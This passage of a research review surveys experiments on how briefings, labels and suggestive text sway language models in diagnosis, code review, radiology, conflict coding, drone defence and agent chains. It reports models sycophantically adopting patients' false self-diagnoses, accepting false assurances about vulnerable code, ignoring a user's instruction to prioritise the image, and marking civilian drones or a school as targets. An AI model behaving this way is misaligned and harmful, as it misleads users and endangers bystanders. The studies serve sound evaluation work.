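| GPT-5-mini | 72.9% | 72.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.2% | 54.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.4% | 61.8% | 25.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 44.7% | 40.6% | 20.9% |
| Med42-70B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 20.1% |
| Med42-8B | 46.2% | 42.3% | 7.7% |

All seven models did worse after the clinicians' advice than after the neighbours', by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. The last four in the table, all specialised medical models, had the largest gaps. When GPT-5-mini switched from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one after the clinicians' advice, it chose the disease they had named 88 per cent of the time. For MedGemma-27B the figure was 97 per cent.

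The two messages differed in wording as well as source. The clinicians had "independently reviewed" the case and "concluded" what it was, while the neighbours "think" so. Fang and colleagues therefore ran a control with GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the source and kept the earlier conversation and the wording of the advice the same. Accuracy was 64.9 per cent when the advice came from clinicians and 71.8 per cent when it came from neighbours. That 6.9-point gap is about half of GPT-5-mini's gap in the main experiment, so the source has an effect of its own, but much of the larger gap probably came from the other differences. Nobody has run this control on the medical models, where the gap was widest.

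The absolute accuracies are probably too high. GPT-5-mini graded many of the free-text diagnoses, and in a sample of those it marked correct, two resident physicians confirmed only 69 per cent. A stricter text-matching rule lowered the scores, but every model was still less accurate after the clinicians' advice than before it.

The model received the clinicians' advice after it had seen all the evidence and written down a diagnosis, so the experiment tests how it revises a diagnosis, not how it first reads the evidence. Because later text usually cannot alter how a model represented earlier text, the clinicians' opinion could change only how the model used findings such as a rash or a blood test. A referral note that names a disease before the findings appear could also change how the model represents them, which ROUNDS does not test. Fang and colleagues also did not score how the models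 described the findings after changing their diagnoses, so the results don't show whether a model reinterpreted the findings or simply deferred to the clinicians.

### When clinicians deserve more trust

A model should give more weight to experienced clinicians than to neighbours. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model diagnoses 60 per cent of such cases correctly, the clinicians are right in 85 per cent, and their errors are independent. The model is right and the clinicians wrong in 9 per cent of cases (0.60 × 0.15), while the clinicians are right and the model wrong in 34 per cent (0.40 × 0.85). When the two disagree, the clinicians' diagnosis is nearly four times as likely to be correct as the model's, so the model should switch. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time should keep its own answer, because it would be right and the clinicians wrong in 13.5 per cent of cases,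 and the reverse would be true in only 8.5 per cent. If neighbours were right 5 per cent of the time, even the weaker model should keep its own answer over theirs.

The models abandoned correct diagnoses without receiving any new clinical evidence, as Fang and colleagues stress, but an opinion from someone who reads the findings better than the model does is still evidence about what those findings mean. As with the earlier verdicts in code review, the models had no information showing that the advice was always wrong, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that they gave it too much weight.

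Without advice, Qwen3-4B and Med42-8B were both about 46 per cent accurate. After identical messages from the clinicians, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell to 38 per cent and Med42-8B's to 8 per cent. Unless Med42-8B had much better reason than Qwen3-4B to doubt its first diagnoses, at least one of the models gave the advice the wrong weight.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, measured the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. They gave 11 small open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, adding one line in which a person at one of four levels of expertise endorsed an answer. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, for example, answered 54 per cent of one set of medical questions correctly without an endorsement. A correct endorsement from a board-certified physician raised its accuracy by 38 points, and an incorrect one lowered it by 36.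 On those figures, the physician's endorsements improve the model's overall accuracy if they are right more than about 48 per cent of the time.

The same model's reaction to a first-year medical student is harder to defend. Its accuracy fell by 13 points when the student endorsed the correct answer, which would make sense only if a first-year student's endorsement made an answer less likely to be correct. Mammen and colleagues also found that the model was more confident when the physician endorsed a wrong answer than when there was no endorsement. They conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but they read each answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when a model works through a question before answering.

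Fang and colleagues also tested divided opinion by describing a panel of five clinicians, one to four of whom supported the correct diagnosis while the rest supported the wrong one. Every model became more accurate with each additional correct vote. Med42-8B rose from 20 to 85 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they tested on only 50 cases, rose from 62 per cent with one correct vote to 96 per cent with four. Part of the benefit came from simply including the correct diagnosis in the advice. In a control, GPT-5-mini scored 59 per cent when the advice named only the wrong disease, 83 per cent when it named both diseases without counting votes, and 62 per cent when it gave the correct disease one vote in five.

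A model can sensibly count votes, but the way the votes are presented should make no difference. When one of the five clinicians on a panel supported the correct diagnosis, Qwen3.8-27B was right 46 per cent of the time after reading a one-sentence summary of the panel's votes and 64 per cent of the time after reading the same votes as five separate statements. The patient was also the same, so the model gave the panel the wrong weight in at least one of the two formats.

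### Patients who press their own diagnosis

A patient is usually also the user, so a model that accepts a patient's self-diagnosis is being sycophantic, which is harder to justify than deferring to a doctor. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated this in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, using 1,273 cases from a medical licensing exam. GPT-4o-mini played the patient and the model under test played the doctor. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the exam's wrong answers from the start, dwelt on the symptoms that fitted it and played down the rest. After three rounds of conversation, the doctor model chose one of four options.

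All six models that Zuo and colleagues compared, which were old by 2026, were less accurate with a biased patient than with a neutral one. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64 to 25 per cent correct, no better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini fell from 70 to 48 per cent, GPT-4o from 82 to 74 and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 73 to 66. Two smaller Gemini 1.5 models lost 20 and 26 points. Each question had three wrong options, so a third of the errors would match the patient's belief by chance, but 81 per cent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors did, as did 47 per cent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The reasoning model o1-mini, which they tested separately, fell only from 87 to 85 per cent.

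Unlike in ROUNDS, the false belief was present from the first message, when the doctor model began to interpret the case. But the belief also changed the evidence, because the doctor model never saw the original exam text, only what the patient emphasised and the answers to its questions. Accuracy could therefore drop because the doctor model agreed with the patient, misread the symptoms or received a worse account of them.

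Zuo and colleagues helped separate these causes by giving o1-mini the finished transcripts of the other models' consultations and having it make the diagnosis. With GPT-3.5 Turbo's transcripts, it scored 79 per cent for neutral patients and 64 per cent for biased ones. That 15-point loss is much smaller than the 39 points GPT-3.5 Turbo lost when it made its own diagnoses, so much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's loss came from how it judged the conversation at the end. But o1-mini lost only 2 points when it questioned the patients itself, so the transcripts with biased patients must also have been worse, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had asked poorer questions, echoed the patient's theory or both. With GPT-4o's transcripts, o1-mini lost 12 points, more than GPT-4o had lost.

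Zuo and colleagues designed their patient as a stress test. Because the patient never wavered and sometimes used the exam's medical vocabulary, they warn that the losses may be larger than they would be in ordinary consultations.

Agreement can also mislead the patient in turn, much as in Siegel's gossip circle. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who shares a hypothesis with a chatbot and receives examples that the chatbot picked to fit it. If the user treats those examples as independent evidence, they will become overconfident, even without any confirmation bias.

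### When the author's identity counts against a statement

Naming a source can also reduce agreement. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, asked o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model rated every statement ten times, each time with a different stated author or none. When no author was named, average agreement was generally above 90 per cent. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, whose developer is Chinese, had the largest overall drop, at about 6 points. Its agreement fell by 24 points on statements about international relations.

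The preprint of *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* includes some of the models' written explanations. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty 85 per cent when the author was described as "a person" and 0 per cent when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason for the second rating was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's rating of a call for universal healthcare fell from 95 to 0 per cent when the author was described as American, on the grounds that the proposal did not match the American system.

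Low trust in the source is a poor explanation for this, because a statement that goes against what its author would be expected to say is, if anything, a little more credible. The models were asked whether they agreed with the statement, but in these examples they seem to have judged whether it was typical of its author. Germani and Spitale similarly suggest that a model judges the text from the viewpoint it expects the author to hold. The statements are opinions, so there is no correct rating, but the text was identical each time and its author's nationality is not an argument for or against it. These are the most striking examples, and on environmental topics the Chinese label had no visible effect.

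### Assurances and alarms about code

Unlike the medical and trivia experiments, which varied the source of a fixed claim, *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) kept the source fixed and varied the claim's direction. The source was a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Its notes on C and C++ functions listed which safety checks guard a risky operation and which are missing. The prompt described the analysis as exact for the function in question.

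The study drew on 916 pairs of functions, each consisting of a vulnerable version and the version after the fix, and eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies. For some of the functions, Liu and Gao altered the notes in one of two ways:

- **False assurance.** The note on a vulnerable function stated that the missing check was there. One such note cited line 12 as the check, when line 12 only returned an error code.
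- **False alarm.** The note on a fixed function stated that a check was missing or did not protect the operation, when in fact it did.

They compared each with true notes about the same operations in the same function, so only the truth of the notes differed. The table shows the first four configurations. Most of these comparisons use 83 vulnerable and 67 fixed functions, but those for DeepSeek-v4-pro use fewer than 30 of each.

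| Model | Vulnerable functions caught: true notes / false assurance | Fixed functions cleared: true notes / false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 75% / 64% | 67% / 79% |
| DeepSeek-flash, reasoning | 87% / 90% | 37% / 55% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97% / 83% | 29% / 32% |
| Qwen-plus | 88% / 87% | 31% / 39% |

Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven new models. False assurances cut detection by 19 points in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 in Qwen3.7-flash and 13 in Qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they raised it in two.

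The models' written answers suggest why. After a false alarm, a model typically went to the flagged operation, found the check and dismissed the note as a false positive. After a false assurance, it more often repeated the note as fact and moved on. DeepSeek-chat disputed 80 per cent of false alarms and 28 per cent of false assurances. Trust in the tool can't explain this difference, because both kinds of note came from the same tool with the same stated reliability. Qwen-plus was an exception, disputing false assurances somewhat more often than false alarms, and the false assurances did not mislead it on these functions.

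Accuracy is an awkward measure of such effects, because a model that already flags nearly every function has little room to flag more. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

assurance shift = share judged safe with false assurances − share judged safe with true notes

alarm shift = share judged vulnerable with false alarms − share judged vulnerable with true notes

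asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The assurance shift was calculated on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on fixed ones. In the seven new models, the assurance shift averaged +0.11 and the alarm shift −0.06. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 after rounding, with a margin of error from +0.10 to +0.24. Six of the seven had a positive asymmetry. The exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged most functions whatever the notes contained.

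If the claims changed the decision threshold, so that an assurance made a model less willing to flag code and an alarm made it more willing, both shifts would be positive, and with equal effects the asymmetry would be zero. But the alarm shift is negative, meaning the models flagged fixed code less often after a false alarm. A threshold change could produce that only if warnings made a model more reluctant to report a flaw. A floor or ceiling effect can't explain it either, since that could shrink a shift to zero but not reverse it.

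The result was much closer to a threshold shift when Shahriar and colleagues told models that an analysis had marked a function safe or vulnerable. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Liu and Gao's notes concerned particular operations, whereas a verdict on a whole function does not direct the model to any particular line. Liu and Gao's prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, while Shahriar and colleagues' models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

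When Liu and Gao asked DeepSeek-chat in a separate request to check each note, it could usually spot both kinds of false note, rejecting 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms. But it also rejected 45 per cent of the *true* warnings, compared with only 2 per cent of the true assurances. Its resistance to false alarms may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to reject warnings, and not just careful checking. That tendency would be harmful whenever the warning was right.

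The size of the effect is also uncertain. On a new set of functions, DeepSeek-chat lost only 6 points when given false assurances, which could be chance. Qwen-plus lost 11, although it had seemed unaffected before.

### Is "hostile" an alarm or an assurance?

A false "hostile" label on the radar contact resembles an alarm, because it warns of danger. If models treat it as they treated the alarms about code, they will search the log for signs of an airliner, and the label may do little harm or even help. But the label also resembles an assurance, because it implies that someone has already identified the contact. If models treat it as an assurance, they may accept the identification and move on to deciding what the ship should do.

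Which of the two happens probably depends on whether the label leads the model to something in the log that could prove it wrong. A model told that a contact is "hostile, and descending" can check the altitudes. Similarly, if a false alarm claims that a fixed function lacks a check, the model can find the check in the code. But if the label is only "hostile", a log with two unanswered calls and an unremarkable speed and height contains nothing that proves the contact harmless. A model could search it thoroughly, find no such proof and become more confident in the label. By Crowe's account, the captain of the Vincennes had no such proof either.

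The diagnoses in ROUNDS are perhaps the closest parallel to the bare label. A wrong diagnosis is often hard to refute from any single finding, and most of the models followed it when it came from experts. This suggests that a bare "hostile" from a credible source would influence a model considerably, but none of these studies settles the question. In ROUNDS, the opinion came after the evidence, and the cases had right answers. In Liu and Gao's study, the direction of a claim determined the work needed to refute it, because disproving an alarm means finding a check and disproving an assurance means establishing that there is none. An experiment would have to vary the direction of the claim and the work needed to refute it separately, with labels such as "hostile", "hostile and descending", "airliner" and "airliner, transmitting a civilian code" on the same ambiguous track.

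Even a claim that is easy to check can do harm if nobody checks it, as with the report that Flight 655 was descending.

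## Images and incident reports read alongside suggestive text

If the petty officer on the Vincennes did say the aircraft was descending, he misreported a number on his own console. This is misreading in the strictest sense, because the error is in what he reported seeing, not only in what he concluded from it. A language model can copy altitudes it receives as text, but it has to put a photograph into words, and a briefing might affect which words it picks. Images are therefore a good way to test for this effect, although most experiments with them ask for a verdict rather than a description.

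### Swapping reports between patients

A doctor's note and an X-ray usually agree, so a correct diagnosis doesn't reveal which of the two a model used. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, got round this by making them disagree. Their method works on yes-or-no diagnoses:

1. Take a patient's image, the text that goes with it and the known diagnosis.
2. Keep the image, swap in the text of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, and ask the model again.
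3. Return to the original pair, keep the text this time, and swap in the other patient's image.
4. Score every answer against the original diagnosis.

A model that relies on the text will fail after the text swap and barely react to the image swap. The study tested six open models on chest X-rays and eye scans: LLaVA 1.5, Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2, Janus-Pro and two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. They relied mainly on the text, though LLaVA-Med did so less than the others.

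In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, the same group (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) then added GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Neither was still a leading model by late 2026. The group used 1,000 chest X-rays, of which half were normal and half showed exactly one of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The models could answer only "yes" or "no", so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the eight models.

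| Model | Matching image and text | Text swapped | Image swapped | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% | 68% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 81% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 78% | 20% | 78% | 78% | 50% |

The other four were Llama 3.2, Janus-Pro and two versions of MedGemma. Medical training didn't solve the problem, since the two MedGemma models fell from 76 to 28 per cent and from 79 to 26 per cent after the text swap. No model scored above 34 per cent after the swap. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 83 to 17 per cent, so about four in five of its correct answers, at minimum, became wrong.

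The text swap and the image swap are one test scored in two ways, since both give the model one patient's image and the text of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. GPT-5 gave the diagnosis that matched the text 82 per cent of the time after either swap. With the text alone, it was right 83 per cent of the time, so it answered the swapped cases almost as if there were no image.

### When the text deserves more trust

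Restrepo and colleagues treat the image as the primary evidence and the report as a later interpretation that may be wrong. That is a fair description of radiology, but nobody told the models that the text belonged to a different patient, and the text was the better clue they had. Suppose a model reads the text correctly 83 per cent of the time and the image 67 per cent, with independent errors that are equally common for healthy and sick patients. The text then has a likelihood ratio of about 4.9 and the image about 2. When they conflict, the odds favour the text by 2.4 to 1, so the model should follow the text every time. It would then score 17 per cent after a text swap, almost exactly what GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored.

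The text may even have contained the answer. Restrepo and colleagues describe it in some places as the patient's clinical history and in others as the radiology report, and their diagnoses come from CheXpert, a labelling scheme that extracts findings from such reports. A report that mentions fluid around the lungs gives a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, so a model has good reason to rely on it, whereas a history of breathlessness is only a hint. A person who noticed a mismatch between the report and the image would presumably say so, but the models could only answer yes or no.

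Restrepo and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to put the image before the report, and the scores hardly changed. GPT-5 scored 18 per cent, when following the instruction should have brought it near the 67 per cent it scored with the image alone. The text being the better clue doesn't justify relying on it here, because the user had said which source to trust. It is also a little suspicious that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were no more accurate with both sources than with the text alone, since the image should help a good reader when the X-ray is clear and the note is vague.

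The same two models did much better with irrelevant text. In another experiment, models received the current X-ray with its correct text, preceded by up to five invented older reports, including ones on the brain, a wrist and a knee. The older reports always described normal findings if the current X-ray was abnormal and abnormal findings if it was normal. With all five added, GPT-5 fell only from 86 to 84 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro from 86 to 85. LLaVA 1.5 fell from 79 to 66 per cent and the newer MedGemma from 85 to 71.

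Restrepo and colleagues conclude that models treat all the text they receive as equally informative. This may be true of the weaker models, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed a report on the current X-ray and nearly ignored one on a knee, which is roughly what they should do. The task may also have been easier for them because the correct text was still there to rely on.

It remains unclear whether the misleading text changed what the models detected in the X-ray. A model might answer "no" because it failed to detect the fluid, or because it detected the fluid but followed the report instead. As with anchors, the model's probabilities could show an influence that doesn't appear in its answer, but asking the model what is in the picture is more direct.

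### Weak eyesight and overruled eyesight

LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2-VL did no better than guessing when they had only the X-ray, so there was little correct image reading for the text to override. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this kind of weakness from cases where a model reads the image correctly but follows the text anyway. They gave models everyday photographs with sentences to complete, such as "Some women are playing … on the beach". From the text alone, the likely word is "volleyball", but in the photograph the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball.

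They also asked simple questions about each photograph, in three steps. The first tested whether the model could find the soccer game. The second tested whether it could identify the women as playing soccer and the men as playing volleyball. The third tested whether it rejected the false claims that the women were playing volleyball or the men soccer.

The useful cases are those where the model guessed the wrong word from the sentence alone. After seeing the photograph, it sometimes corrected the word and sometimes kept it. When Gemma 3 4B kept the wrong word, it had passed the first check 93 per cent of the time, the second 88 per cent and the third only 16 per cent. When it corrected the word, it had passed the third check 60 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL 7B and two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 showed the same pattern, passing the third check in 25 to 30 per cent of uncorrected cases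 and 53 to 61 per cent of corrected ones.

This result could come from a tendency to say "yes" rather than from the text leading the model to see a volleyball game in the picture. The right answer was always "yes" in the first two steps and always "no" in the third, so a model that tends to say "yes" to any plausible question would pass the first two and fail the third, whatever the picture showed. The high scores on the first two steps are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the model read the pictures accurately.

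The cases in which a model passed all three checks are more informative, because a habit of saying "yes" can't explain them. Fang and colleagues divided these cases by how strongly the sentence alone had favoured the wrong word over the right one. In all five models they tested (the fifth was Gemma 3 12B), final accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower when the wording was most suggestive. The largest gap comes from comparing 43 cases with 99, so chance could account for much of it. Text can apparently override a correct reading of the image, but even with the most suggestive wording, the models completed about nine sentences in ten correctly.

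In a further test with a similar result, Fang and colleagues reworded sentences to make the wrong word less likely while keeping the meaning, for instance by changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". The rewording could change the word a model chose without changing its answers about the photograph. They deliberately selected pairs of sentences that had this effect, so the test shows that it can happen but not how often. All five models were small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Fang and colleagues suggest that the bias is harder to detect in stronger models when the conflict is this simple.

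Models can also misreport a picture when the accompanying text is neutral. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a chicken. They then asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 all counted correctly in the original images. In the altered images, they were right 17 per cent of the time on average, and 76 per cent of their answers matched the original image instead.

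When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name on the altered image, accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points. Only this drop can be attributed to the name. Nearly all of the error came from what the models had learned in training, but if the study had tested only images with the name on them, all of it would have looked like an effect of the name.

### Loaded words in conflict reports

An incident report includes its writer's interpretation, so a coder has to separate what happened from how the writer felt about it. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested whether models can do this with events from Nigeria and Cameroon. The events and their correct labels came from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a widely used database of political violence. The models classified 1,000 events per country as battles, violence against civilians, explosions,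 protests, riots or strategic developments.

The four general-purpose models were Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They had 3 to 7 billion parameters, which was very small by the standards of late 2026. Muki and Owolabi also built two specialised models, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, by training existing models further on 81,104 African events from the database.

They then changed the wording of event descriptions. Phrases that cast the violence as illegitimate changed up to 66.7 per cent of the general models' verdicts in Cameroon and up to 34.2 per cent in Nigeria. The two specialised models' verdicts barely changed. These percentages are maximums, so most combinations of model and phrase must have had smaller effects, and a phrase that mattered in one country could make no difference in the other.

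These phrases were part of the event text, unlike a briefing that arrives separately, so they changed the evidence itself. A reader may fairly treat a loaded word as a clue. In a hypothetical report that soldiers "slaughtered" a group of men, the word suggests that the men were not fighting back, which would make the event violence against civilians rather than a battle.

Muki and Owolabi limited this defence by using events with low ambiguity, where the description should be enough to determine the category and an emotive phrase should add little. That makes the changed verdicts harder to justify. But the study doesn't test ambiguous reports, where loaded wording would probably have more effect.

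Without any added phrases, the general models labelled only 62 to 70 per cent of events correctly in Cameroon and 65 to 79 per cent in Nigeria. The phrases had a larger peak effect in Cameroon, perhaps because more of the labelling decisions there were close. Even without a phrase, Gemma labelled up to 18 per cent of battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake, so a phrase that made violence sound illegitimate would push it further in the same direction.

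Small size alone doesn't explain the problem, because AfroConfliLLAMA was trained from the same small Llama model that did poorly. The extra training raised accuracy in Cameroon from 69 to 96 per cent. It may have taught the model to ignore emotive language. Or it may have moved the model's probabilities so far from the decision threshold that emotive phrases no longer change its verdicts, in which case adding one should still shift the probabilities a little.

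The specialised models resisted loaded phrases, but the name of the actor still affected their labels, much as the stated author affected verdicts on code. Muki and Owolabi report that the models treated violence by state forces in Nigeria as legitimate 36.5 per cent more often than violence by other armed groups in identical tactical situations.

### Contacts without labels

Studies of X-rays and news reports do not closely resemble the case of a radar contact that somebody has called hostile. Drone-defence simulations are closer, because models have to decide from an image whether an approaching object is a threat. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026), a model commanded four defending drones and received an unlabelled image of each contact. Each contact had a 70 per cent chance of being an enemy drone, 15 per cent of being a bird and 15 per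 cent of being a civilian drone.

Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played 80 games. They went after a bird at most once in all 240 games. Civilian drones, which have the same four-rotor shape as the enemy's, were much harder to identify correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent a defender after a civilian drone 134 times, and once explained that the contact "appears to be a hostile drone".

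The instructions in every game stated that most contacts were genuine threats. This briefing might have led the models to mistake civilian drones for threats. But Acharya and colleagues did not test a version without that statement, so their results show that the models misidentified drones but don't establish the cause. The statement was also true, so it gave the models a fair reason to pursue a doubtful contact.

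In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), the model evaluator Vals AI gave AI models real satellite images of part of Minab, Iran, and asked them to mark and prioritise targets. Many misidentified an elementary school as a target. The school is beside a military complex, and a US strike had hit it in February 2026.

A request to mark targets implies that the image contains some, so the task may have influenced how the models read the school building. Other explanations are at least as plausible. From above, a school next to a base can look like part of the base, and a model told to find targets may mark every large building in view. Vals AI was testing whether models would take on such work and did not specifically evaluate their targeting accuracy. Attributing the error to the military request would require giving the models the same image with a neutral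 request, such as to say what each building is probably used for. If a model called the building a school under the neutral request and a barracks under the military one, that would be a dangerous briefing effect.

### One sentence of warning

Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, showed models the same pictures with and without one sentence of warning. In their simulation, four drones defended an area against four intruders while a bird and two civilian drones flew nearby. The models received each contact's position and velocity as text, along with a reference photograph. A defender was lost if it hit any contact, so one that chased a bird could be lost without stopping an intruder.

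The more capable of the two models tested was GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent model in late 2026. It played two roles. As commander, it assigned a task to every defender. In the team role, each defender had its own copy of the model, which rated how much each contact was worth pursuing and dropped any contact it rated zero. The model did well with ordinary photographs. In both roles, it dropped every bird and more than 90 per cent of civilian drones. It dropped 1 per cent of intruders in the team role and, as commander, left 16 per cent of them without a pursuer.

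Ullah and colleagues then replaced the intruders' photographs with pictures of drones built from stuffed birds. The disguise was poor, since mechanical parts were visible, two of the four pictures showed the drone in someone's hand, and another showed it on an office desk. Finally, they repeated these games after adding one sentence to the prompt, "Some red intruders may be disguised as birds" (red was the intruders' colour). The table gives the share of decisions in which GPT-6.1 Sol dropped a contact or left it without a pursuer.

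| Contact | Team, no warning | Team, warning | Commander, no warning | Commander, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised intruders | 59% | 0% | 61% | 25% |
| Real birds | 100% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Civilian drones | 72% | 33% | 77% | 93% |

The warning helped the defence. GPT-6.1 Sol's teams destroyed 14 of 20 intruders in each role, up from four in the team role and two as commander. But it seems to have worked differently in the two roles. In the team role, the model became less likely to drop anything, including real birds, which resembles a lower decision threshold. This did little harm, because a rating above zero doesn't necessarily lead to a pursuit, and the team lost no defenders to birds or civilian drones after the warning.

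As commander, the model seemed to get better at telling contacts apart. If a defender sent after an intruder counts as a hit and one sent after a civilian drone as a false alarm, d′ rises from about 0.5 to 2.1, while c moves only from 0.5 to 0.4. Some of that gain may have arisen because the commander had only four defenders, and any it sent after an intruder could not chase a civilian drone.

The model's written reasons are the closest thing in these studies to a changed description of a picture. Without the warning, the commander wrote of one photograph that "Contact 2 is a bird". With the warning, it wrote that the contact in the same photograph "appears bird-disguised but has mechanical-looking appendages", though the appendages were there both times.

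In this case, the briefing improved the model's description of the image. Like the news that airline crews are monitoring the emergency channel, the warning was a legitimate reason to interpret the evidence differently, because it was about how an intruder might come to look like a bird.

The two descriptions are limited evidence. Even without the warning, the model described some of the stuffed birds as "artificial bird-like drones", so it could sometimes notice the disguise unaided. Ullah and colleagues quote the first reply that mentions each photograph, and those replies come from different moments in different games. The study used only five starting set-ups and gives no margins of error for this part. The control wasn't perfectly neutral either, since every prompt mentioned that birds shared the airspace, which may have encouraged the model to see birds.

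The warning helped the cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, much less. In one of its teams, the share of disguised intruders that it gave a low priority rose from 44 to 56 per cent after the warning. In one game with the warning, it wrote as commander that two disguised intruders "appear to be birds based on their visual identification".

The pictures also outweighed the text, contrary to what the X-ray study would suggest. Disguised intruders often flew faster than any bird or civilian drone could, and the models were given the velocities, but they still dropped or downgraded between 10 and 56 per cent of these fast intruders, depending on the team. The results may differ because a medical report gives the answer almost directly, whereas a velocity has to be interpreted. If so, the word "hostile" alone would probably sway a model more than radar readings that point the other way.

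Testing whether a briefing causes misreading would require a false briefing. An experimenter could warn the model about disguised drones when every bird is real, and ask it to describe each photograph before making any decision. The real birds in this simulation were a gull, a raven and a black kite, and the warning made the model in the team role much less likely to dismiss them. Ullah and colleagues quote the model's comments on the stuffed birds after the warning, but not its comments on the real ones. A report of mechanical parts on the gull would be misreading in the strictest sense.

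## Briefings passed along a chain of agents

The models in the drone games had the photographs as well as the warning. In many agent systems, the model that makes the decision never receives the original evidence, such as a photograph, radar track or blood test. Its briefing is another agent's description of that evidence. If the first agent was guessing, the next one may receive the guess as background information.

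### How "possible hostile" becomes "hostile"

Suppose four agents handle the radar contact. Only the sensor agent has the track and the radio log, and each of the others works from the previous agent's message.

| Agent | Message it passes on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor agent | "Aircraft 25 miles out at 9,000 feet and 350 knots, roughly inbound. No reply to two calls. Possible hostile, about 18 per cent." | Nothing important |
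| Analyst | "Possible hostile inbound at 350 knots, not responding to calls." | The estimate, the distance, the height and the number of calls |
| Report writer | "Hostile aircraft inbound, not responding." | The speed and the word "possible" |
| Planner | "Hostile. Recommend engaging." | The silence, which was the only evidence of an attack |

This can happen even if no agent is careless, because summaries are supposed to be short and "possible" is an easy word to cut. But the planner can no longer tell that the label began as a guess, or that the guess was based on two unanswered calls. If it treats the label and "not responding" as separate evidence, it counts the same silence twice.

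The planner never had the radio log, so it inherited an error (error propagation) rather than misreading the log. An agent can misread an observation because of a label only if it has both. The two faults can occur in the same chain. If the analyst had written "refusing to answer calls", it would have misread "no reply", and later agents could have spread the mistake by copying it. Most studies of agent chains show copying.

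### False figures in a four-agent chain

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured how false numbers pass through a chain of four agents. A researcher agent extracted figures from US company filings, an analyst computed changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into a short narrative, and a reviewer checked the narrative for consistency. Only the researcher had the filings, and the messages between agents included no source references or confidence scores.

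A program planted 346 errors in the researcher's output for 140 questions before passing it to the analyst, changing amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In the first experiment, all four agents were GPT-4o-mini. After each stage, Singh and Pawar looked for the errors using GPT-4o, which did not have the filings and flagged figures that seemed suspicious, and a program that compared the numbers with the true ones.

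| Text checked | Errors flagged by GPT-4o | Errors flagged by the matching program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72% | 92% |
| Analyst's | 60% | 73% |
| Writer's | 53% | 65% |
| Reviewer's | 51% | 67% |

The paper illustrates the decline with Boeing's cost of goods. The researcher reports $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion, the analyst uses that figure to calculate an 8.3 per cent rise, and the writer blames supply chain disruptions for the rise. By then, a reader would have to reverse the analyst's calculation to find the mistake.

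Some of the decline may have occurred only because figures were left out of the text. When Singh and Pawar ran the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, 92 per cent of the false figures remained after the analyst's stage but only 66 per cent after the writer's, probably because a short narrative leaves out many numbers.

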